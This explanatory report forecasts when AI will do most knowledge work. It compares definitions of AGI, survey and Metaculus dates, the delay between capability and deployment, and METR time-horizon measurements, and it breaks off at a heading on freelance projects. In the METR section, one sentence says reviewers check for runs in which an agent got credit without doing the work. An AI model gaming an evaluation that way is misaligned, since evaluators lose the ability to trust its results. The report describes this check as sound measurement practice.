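# When AI will do most knowledge work better than most people: definitions, bottlenecks and the delay before deployment

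## What is being forecast, and why ability and use have different dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems that match or exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks, rather than at a single one such as chess or translation. Researchers define it in several ways. Under the economic definition, which bears most directly on employment, a system is AGI when it can do enough of the work that people do for pay. In this report, AGI means AI that can do most knowledge work better than most people. Forecasts of when it will arrive range from the late 2020s to well past the middle of the century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same name for different events, so two dates are comparable only if they refer to the same event.

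### Knowledge work

Knowledge work is paid work that produces information, decisions or designs, and that people can do mostly at a computer. Accountancy is a nearly pure example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, an official US job description, lists examining financial statements for accuracy, computing the taxes a client owes and preparing the returns. The task list at O*NET OnLine, a US Department of Labor database of occupations, also includes advising clients on estate plans, directing the staff who keep the records, checking whether employees understand the organisation's objectives, and auditing taxpayers on site. Preparing a tax return only requires turning some documents into another document. Finding out what employees understand probably requires talking to them, and an on-site audit requires someone to be there.

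Civil engineers do less of their work at a desk. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civil Engineers*, they analyse survey reports and maps, estimate costs, plan roads and water systems in design software and apply for permits. All of these tasks produce files. But they also carry out or oversee surveying and manage construction, commonly splitting their time between an office and building sites.

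An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and whether it counts as knowledge work is a matter of degree. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) set a threshold when they chose occupations for *GDPval*, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. They took each occupation's O*NET task list, had a language model label every task digital or non-digital, and weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. They included occupations whose weighted tasks were at least 60% digital. These include software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also registered nurses, who keep records as well as giving bedside care. Both the threshold and the labels are open to dispute. Even so, up to 40% of a "digital" occupation may be work that a computer cannot deliver as a file, so a system that does every digital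 task in a job may still be unable to do the job.

Official US employment figures have no category for knowledge workers, so their share of employment has to be estimated from broader groups. In October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, management, professional and related occupations made up 44.9% of the 164.2 million people in work, and office and administrative support made up another 9.9%. The total, just under 55%, is surely too high, because the professional group includes a great deal of hands-on work. *The Professional and Technical Workforce*, from the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, counts about 10.1 million healthcare practitioners and technicians and 9.4 million people in education and libraries in that group in 2023. Removing both lowers the total to about 43%. That is probably too low, since it excludes university lecturers as well as surgeons,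 and leaves out everyone in sales (8.5%), some of whom work mostly by phone and screen. Half of American employment, or around 80 million people, is a fair round figure.

### From the OpenAI charter to a narrower definition

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which described AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. The Next Web's news report *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (10 April 2018) quoted the phrase as OpenAI's new mission.

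“Highly autonomous” suggests something like an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code editor. It rules out a chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next. “Outperform humans” doesn't specify which humans. “Most” is the hardest word to pin down, because one could count tasks, jobs or wages. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also find “most” unclear, along with which tasks qualify. They still base their own definition on the charter's, but shift the emphasis from autonomy to measurable performance. OpenAI's recent statement *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI.

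*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) records a standing objection to the whole approach: economic value is not a property of a mind, so a system could become "more general" overnight because wages changed. That matters if the aim is to understand intelligence, but much less if the aim is to find out when machines will do people's work.

A more practical problem is that the charter's wording covers all work, including bricklaying, driving and cooking. Suppose a system did everything desk workers do, but nothing else. By headcount, it would cover about half of American employment, so whether it did "most" work would depend on how jobs such as nursing were classified. By pay, it would qualify more easily because knowledge workers tend to earn more. The median civil engineer, for example, earned $99,590 in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers. The definition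 is a poor basis for forecasting a date because the same system could meet it by one measure and fail it by the other.

Many forecasters therefore restrict the question to non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of a standing panel, covers only "primarily non-physical" occupations. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, asks about knowledge-work jobs. The main reason is that physical work needs robots, and somebody has to design, build and install each one, whereas a company can offer a new model to customers everywhere over the internet. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists lagging robotics among the reasons why AI's wider effects could come late. If a definition requires both kinds of work, its date is the later of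 the two, which is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do office work such as accounting.

Another reason is that a definition may be meant to measure the mind and not the quality of the body attached to it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and touch on these grounds. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related view, that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for it to count as general.

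*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) disputes this, arguing that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than mental ones, so leaving them out is a value judgement that ranks the mental above the physical. That seems right as a criticism of the word “general”. It matters less for a forecast about desk work, provided nobody reads the date as covering the other half of the labour force.

### Existence, release and use

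People use "the arrival of AGI" for three different events, which could be years apart. In the preparation of company tax returns, for example, the first is when an AI system could do the whole job better than most accountants, perhaps while only its developer has access to it. The second is when the developer sells access at a price that an accounting firm would pay. The third is when ordinary firms hand the system most of their returns.

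Existence is the hardest of these to observe from outside. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its best internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics. The public learned of this ability from the company rather than by using the model. The date may be unclear even inside a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues point out that benchmarks can establish narrow performance, but the broad abilities people care most about may be difficult to verify under controlled conditions.

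Release depends on price as well as on the developer's willingness to sell. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and inference is the use of a trained model to do work. More compute during inference often produces better answers, because the model can work on a problem for longer or try it many times. 80,000 Hours estimates that a buyer might pay 100,000 times more to get abilities two years early. That price might be worth paying to solve a single scientific problem, but it wouldn't be for a tax return, so the accountant would keep that work even though a machine could do it.

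The Forecasting Research Institute deals with this by including price in its definition. Its AGI has to be commercially available, with an inference cost no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour, so its dates are for release. Other forecasters require only that the capability exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a common forecasting threshold as the automation of more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, with a role counted as soon as automating it is feasible, even if nobody has done it.

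How soon AI is used depends on organisations. A firm has to buy the system, connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change what its staff do. Some firms will do this in a month, and others will wait until a competitor forces them to.

The capability date is when an AI system exists that could do the work in the definition. The deployment date is when AI systems do a stated share of that work. The diffusion gap is the time between them. Alexander uses the term in Astral Codex Ten to cover releasing the system, spreading it through society, getting past regulation and fitting it to particular jobs, so release at a workable price falls inside the gap.

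A deployment forecast has to state what share of the work AI must be doing, because the date depends on it. Alexander sets the capability threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the deployment threshold at half of them. A deployment threshold of a tenth would give a much earlier date, possibly before the capability date, because AI might take over bookkeeping and customer support before any system could do most other knowledge work.

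Sarma and colleagues give an example of the confusion that follows when people skip this step, in which a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, even though the press would present them as opponents. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when the economy will change. The two predictions are compatible if the economic effect comes about fifteen years after the capability.

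### How to read a forecast date

A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster whose median for AGI is 2050 may think it nearly as likely to arrive in the 2030s as around 2050, and may also see a real chance that it never arrives.

Careful forecasters give a probability distribution, usually as the dates by which they put the chance at 25%, 50% and 75%. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, which ran in April and May 2026, the median expert's dates were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The middle half of the probability covers 26 years, 11 before the median and 15 after it. The forecast can therefore justify preparing for this level of AI in the 2030s, even though it puts the chance of reaching it by 2039 at only 25%.

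Headlines tend to omit that these dates assume AGI arrives before 2100, or more exactly that most of the panel will agree by then that it has. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%, and the even-odds date moves from 2050 to somewhere in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them.

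### The position in December 2026

The AI models on public sale in December 2026 are very good at some kinds of knowledge work. They write and test software, build spreadsheets and statistical models, and find security flaws that human experts had missed for decades. 80,000 Hours reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling of a benchmark of research-level mathematics that had been released little more than a year earlier. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in May that agents were doing in hours or days what people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance had done in weeks or months. This is one employer's account, but it is striking because Griffin had called most of AI's output garbage in January. The RAND study is a more modest example. Language models wrote most of its prose in late 2025, and the human researchers directed them,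 checked the facts and removed references to papers that did not exist.

These systems have not replaced most knowledge workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, management, professional and related occupations made up 43.8% of US employment in 2024 and 44.9% in October 2026, an increase of about three million people. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a yearly average, the second covers a single month, and the agency revises its population estimates every January. The figures also count people rather than tasks, so an accountant who now checks returns that an AI agent prepared is counted the same way as before.

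## How the wording of the definition moves the date

The 2050 date in the previous section came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions). LEAP's definition of AGI settles most of the points that other definitions leave open. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for the panel as a commercially available system that meets two criteria. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It also costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

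A forecaster who changed any of these clauses would have to change the date too, in some cases by many years.

### The share of tasks

AI masters the tasks in a job at different times. In accountancy, it might compute tax bills reliably years before it could work out why a client's records don't add up. A definition that requires half of the tasks is met midway through this sequence, while one that requires all of them is met only when AI masters the last and hardest task.

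A toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone listed every task in knowledge work, along with the year in which AI mastered it, and the years followed a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of five years. These numbers are invented. The date by which AI has mastered a share *p* of the tasks is then

date = 2030 + 5 × z(*p*)

where z(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the centre at which the share *p* lies below. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. So AI masters half of the tasks by 2030, 90% by about 2036 and 99% by about 2042. Two forecasters could agree about every task on the list and still quote dates twelve years apart.

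Demanding definitions are also sensitive to the spread of dates at which AI masters different tasks. If the standard deviation were ten years, AI would still master half of the tasks by 2030, but it would reach 90% in about 2043 and 99% in about 2053. People who agree about when AI will master the typical task can therefore disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how long the last tasks will take.

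LEAP's threshold is stricter than "90%" sounds, because AI has to reach it in every occupation. Suppose the five-year spread combines a standard deviation of three years between the midpoints of different occupations with a standard deviation of four years between the tasks within each occupation. AI still masters 90% of all tasks by about 2036. But if there are 100 occupations, the slowest will typically have its midpoint in 2037 or 2038, and AI will need another five years to reach 90% of its tasks. The word "every" therefore moves the date to about 2043, roughly six years later. Real tasks may not follow a bell curve, and if a few take far longer than the rest, the effect will be larger.

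### The person to beat, the price and the judge

AI will normally pass the median accountant before it passes the best one. The delay between the two depends on how fast AI moves through the range of human ability. If it gained half a standard deviation of human performance each year, it would take about two and a half years to get from the median professional to the 90th percentile, and another three to four years to reach the best in a thousand. Faster progress would shorten both intervals, so this clause matters most to people who expect slow progress.

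For “better than most people”, the useful comparison is with most of the people who do the work for a living, which is still a lower bar than LEAP's. Most people in general can't prepare a company tax return at all, so beating them at it is easy and has little economic meaning.

LEAP also fixes the standard at the performance of professionals in 2025. Without that clause, the standard would change over time. An accountant in 2035 will presumably have AI tools, and a system working alone would have to outperform an accountant using those tools.

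A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no price limit, and "the vast majority" of all tasks is probably easier to reach than 90% in every occupation. The post's main text presents the two criteria as the definition panellists received, so the 2050 date applies to them, not to the event in the footnote.

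The effect of a price limit is easier to estimate. If the cost of a given ability halved every year, a system that had just met LEAP's ceiling of five times the cost of human labour would match that cost about 2.3 years later. An otherwise identical definition that required AI to be cheaper than people would therefore be met more than two years after LEAP's. Including physical work can also only make the date later, since it adds tasks and removes none.

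Someone also has to decide whether AGI has arrived. LEAP requires more than half of its panellists to agree that it has, so each of them is forecasting colleagues' opinions as well as the state of the technology. Other judges, such as the consultancy Forrester, are less strict. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) applies a definition that the firm had published 13 months earlier, and finds that OpenAI's Astra model meets it. Few people at LEAP would call that AGI. Forrester itself places this "barely competent" AGI at the first of four stages, and describes current models as unreliable and in need of close supervision.

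### Seventy years between two similar questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, provides the best evidence of how much wording matters. It reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023, so their dates reflect opinion at that time.

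Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when “unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers”. Others gave dates for the full automation of labour (FAOL), which requires that machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions covered physical as well as mental work, and respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible and ignore whether anybody would adopt it.

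Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the dates were 2037 and 2116. Earlier rounds of the survey, in 2016 and 2022, also gave later dates for FAOL than for HLMI.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
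|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is puzzling because jobs consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, no part of any occupation seems left for them to learn. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier if some tasks belong to no job.

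Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they suggest several, starting with a difference in the instructions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. The published numbers make this unlikely to be the main cause. The HLMI forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it is probably near 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is only 10%. Disruption could explain that difference only if respondents thought there was about a two-thirds chance that a disaster would stop AI progress within fourteen years.

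In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents might picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. One of their own results counts against this. When they asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the largest category of answers was computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by science, with 77. Healthcare practitioners, managers, and people in the arts and media came next. If robotics were the main obstacle, one would expect plumbers and electricians near the top. Some of the jobs respondents named do involve hands-on work, so the explanation may account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

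Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. The FAOL group answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before the question about all jobs together, and anyone who thinks about surgeons is likely to think about hospitals, patients and licences too. If respondents did take adoption into account, the 2116 date is partly a forecast of deployment.

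The same series of questions could have had a simpler effect. A person who hears "every task" may think of typical tasks, whereas someone who has just named the hardest job to automate will have that job in mind. In the toy example, this is the difference between the 50% and 99% dates, which was only twelve years. A 69-year gap would require a spread of about 30 years instead of five, which is large but not absurd for people who think some jobs are a century away.

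The method of averaging can then widen any existing gap. Grace and colleagues recorded the answer "never" as 100 million years. If three in ten respondents gave such answers, the other seven would have to reach an average of 71% before the combined forecast reached 50%. This can create a gap only if more people answered "never", or named a very distant date, for occupations than for tasks, but it can turn a moderate difference of opinion into a difference of decades. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps of the method, fitting a curve to each answer and combining the curves, depend on the analyst's judgement.

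The wording most likely affects the date through a mixture of forecasters thinking about hard cases, forecasters starting to think about adoption, and averaging, but no published test separates these effects.

The date can move even when the event stays the same. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within certain numbers of years. The first group's 50% date was 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's was 2057, 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

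Grace and colleagues also estimated a date without asking respondents for one. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, or 2042, which is close to the HLMI date and far from the FAOL date. This is some reason to trust the earlier HLMI date more, although the method covers one area of research at a time and ignores acceleration.

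A few of the survey's forecasts can now be checked. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. When the survey ran again in December 2024, the median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems, found by its AI agents. Mathematics may be a special case because a computer can check a proof, so it would be wrong to move every date in the survey a quarter of a century earlier. But the researchers' familiarity with AI evidently didn't prevent a very large error.

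### From a conditional date to an even chance

LEAP's 2050 date needs a different correction because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of that at 80%, but the median superforecaster's date was 2047.

Without the assumption, the experts' even-odds date is the year *t* for which

0.8 × F(*t*) = 0.5

where F(*t*) is the chance of AGI by year *t*, assuming that it arrives before 2100. This gives F(*t*) = 0.625, so the even-odds date is the 62.5% point of the conditional forecast.

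That point lies halfway between 50%, which the experts dated to 2050, and 75%, which they dated to 2065. A straight line between the two dates puts it in mid-2057, and a bell curve or a more lopsided curve puts it in 2056 or 2057. The figures are only precise enough to say "the late 2050s". If the superforecasters' dates had a similar spread, their even-odds year would be about 2054.

A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* mentions an earlier survey in which superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2081, 34 years later than in the more recent one. They may well have become less sceptical since then, but the gap doesn't show by how much, because the surveys used different definitions and had different participants.

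### Abilities, task lengths and tests

Some researchers define AGI by what a mind can do, without reference to the labour market. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

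GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only these two scores in August 2026, so there is no official figure for the much stronger models now on sale. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd doubts that the later GPT-5.4 would reach 100% on every ability, even with added software to help with memory.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage because models don't keep learning from experience after training. They think fixing this needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced reasoning models in 2024, while ordinary engineering will probably fix GPT-5's other shortfalls. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the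 end of 2030.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. At that rate, it would pass 95% in September 2028. But a trend based on two scores is very weak, and the remaining points may be harder to gain than the earlier ones.

A greater difficulty is that a high total doesn't necessarily mean a system could do a job. Because the score is an average, a system could reach 90% without being able to store any long-term memories. It might do excellent work for an accounting firm, but the firm would have to explain the client's affairs again the next day. Khoja and Hiscott themselves say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. By that standard, the lowest of the ten scores would be the right summary, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Todd suspects that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI,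 since some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale based on time. A *t*-AGI is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI can answer questions about a short passage or look up a fact. A one-hour AGI can do most of the separate tasks in office jobs, such as giving a legal opinion. A one-day AGI can negotiate a business deal or review a scientific paper, and a one-month AGI can supervise a large project. Ngo thought a one-year AGI could do basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts. Ngo estimated that systems at the time were one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming one-hour AGIs.

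Most definitions do not state how much work counts as one task. An accountant can answer a client's question about a deduction in a minute, but may need a day to prepare the return. Managing the client's tax affairs takes years, although it consists largely of shorter pieces. Whether AI can do "90% of an accountant's tasks" therefore depends on whether one counts the pieces or the whole.

The scale works best if AI improves at a similar pace across different kinds of work, and so far it hasn't. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take an expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Four months later, OpenAI published its agents' solution to a Millennium problem that had been open for decades. No single value of *t* describes both results, so the date AI meets the definition depends on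 which tasks count towards “most cognitive tasks”.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, takes a third approach and lists specific tests. Its easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the four criteria. The system must pass a type of Turing test (in which judges try to tell the machine from a person), score 90% on questions that need everyday knowledge, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

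The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, answer expert-level questions from many fields, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car.

In the second half of 2026, the median date on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weaker system and 8 November 2030 for the stronger one. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the first, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the second. The 2030 date is about twenty years before LEAP's, even though it also requires a physical robot. Metaculus's system has to pass a handful of tests once, whereas LEAP's has to outperform very good professionals in every desk job at a limited price, so the gap does not mean that Metaculus users are twenty years more optimistic about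 office work.

Small details in a list of tests can also delay the date. The definition of the weaker system allows its developers to include no more than a few SAT papers in its training data. A company that trains models on much of the internet would struggle to show that it had kept to this limit, however good the model was at mathematics. The Decoder reported some years ago that the median forecast for this question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 has passed, and the question is still open.

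In February 2025, the forecast date for the stronger system was April 2030. It moved to June 2033 by October 2025 and to November 2030 a year later, although the wording stayed the same. A separate Metaculus forecast, listed beside *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (Metaculus, 2021), gives a rough idea of how much the extra criteria delay the date. In October 2025, its median date for passing a long, adversarial Turing test was May 2029, four years earlier than the date for the full list of criteria, which adds robotics and other requirements. Only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, against about 1,800 for the full list, so some of the difference may come from who made the forecasts.

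### Whether AGI is too vague to forecast

Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, makes nine predictions for the following year, the last of which is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong, although Benaich does grade the report's predictions. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Differing definitions could also explain why Forrester says that AGI is here while LEAP's experts say 2050, and the two may not disagree about the facts.

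The researcher survey gives the sceptic a stronger argument, which is that a definition can't help much if respondents have no settled opinion. Rephrasing the question doubles the time until the forecast date, and the date moves by 69 years between two nearly equivalent events, so it is reasonable to suspect that respondents are making up an answer on the spot.

LEAP is partly a response to this problem. It is a three-year project that collects forecasts as probabilities. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), its founders wanted to replace conflicting stories about AI's future with numbers that others could compare. Most of its questions concern narrower milestones than AGI, and some of the forecasts can already be checked against results. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. The Mythos result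 of three hours and six minutes came out while the survey was still running. Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

These forecasts were too low, but the forecasters could measure by how much. Todd attributes the error to assuming that a recent acceleration would partly fade and to misjudging how scores rise on a benchmark. Nobody could learn anything comparable from the forecast “AGI 2027”. The reply to the sceptic therefore works for precise milestones, but less well for AGI itself, because a milestone that is easy to score tends to cover a small part of what people want to know. A perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would be little help in predicting when an accounting firm could hand over its work to AI.

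LEAP's definition of AGI is a compromise between the two. It names the share of tasks, the comparison and the price, but it covers so many occupations that no one could run all the tests, so a vote has to decide whether it has been met. Forecasters interested in knowledge work could split it into narrower questions. For example, they could ask when a system that costs less than an accountant's time will prepare 90% of small companies' tax returns with fewer errors than the median accountant. An accounting firm could check the answer against its own files. With a similar question for each large occupation, forecasters could estimate when most knowledge work will be automated without having to agree on what AGI is.

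## How well AI systems do professional work now

Broad studies of how well AI systems do professional work seem to conflict. By late 2026, the best systems could often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. But in summer 2026, one of the best models matched professionals on fewer than one in six of a set of real freelance projects. Both results are probably right, because the software tasks come with full instructions and answers that a program can check, while the freelance projects have to satisfy a client.

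### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, produces the best-known measure, the time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

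To find the human times, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, asks them to finish as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A typical task gets about four human attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program marks the results. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got credit without doing the work. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

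A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When agents succeed at such tasks, they are usually several times faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

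METR's standard tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained with a clear test of success. A two-hour time horizon on these tasks therefore does not mean that an AI can do any two hours of office work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The human comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because the people METR times know little about the project before they start. They resemble new employees or freelancers more than people who have worked on it for years.

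A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, preparing a thousand simple tax returns is a short task repeated, but correcting one client's books might be a long task if each correction exposes another error.

According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By May, the strongest models were solving so many of the tasks that METR warned readers not to rely on measurements above 16 hours.

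Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or about eleven months at that pace. That roughly matches what happened, although the five-hour and forty-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

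If the pace held, by mid-2027 models would reach tasks that take a person a working month, and by the summer of 2028 tasks that take a working year. On Richard Ngo's scale, described earlier, they would then be close to doing basically everything, but only if METR's tasks represented knowledge work as a whole.

### How far to trust the horizon

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement, especially for long tasks. Paying several professionals to spend days on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail. METR's January 2026 task set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others (METR, 2026). The times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. Separately, the strongest models could do nearly all the tasks in the older set,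 which left few hard enough to show their limits. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reports.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on uncertainty in the human task times, which METR treats as exact. The reanalysis allowed for tasks with few attempts, tasks that people had failed, and tasks whose length was a guess. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

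A forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. When horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the current horizon moves the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months. Even the full width of the Opus 4.6 interval corresponds to only about 13 months. Over a long forecast, a small error in the doubling time shifts the date more, because it accumulates with each doubling.

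ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one problem that would affect the doubling time. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned whether difficulty for AI rises evenly with the time tasks take people. They analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models using item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates from the same set of answers. They could then compare each task's difficulty for AI with its human time. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly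 small improvement, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, took a much larger one.

Some of the apparent progress of models such as GPT-4o, whose horizons lay in the flat stretch, was therefore an effect of the scale. But the whole trend shouldn't be dismissed, because when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities instead, rescaled to fit the chart, the result was almost identical to METR's original. They also don't dispute that growth has been exponential. Their more important warning is that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than the 30 hours or so covered by their data. There could be another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one that would hold them up for years.

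Outside software, how long a task takes people may be a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. METR found only a weak relationship when it tried the method on video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens, Thompson and colleagues at MIT found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This makes sense, since some work takes people a long time only because there is a lot of it. An accountant might need a day to match 3,000 payments to invoices and ten minutes to notice that a client's explanation is implausible, but the matching may be easier to automate. The time horizon is a good measure of progress in software, but it shouldn't be used to rank an accountant's tasks by how easily AI could do them.

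### Freelance projects and office assignments

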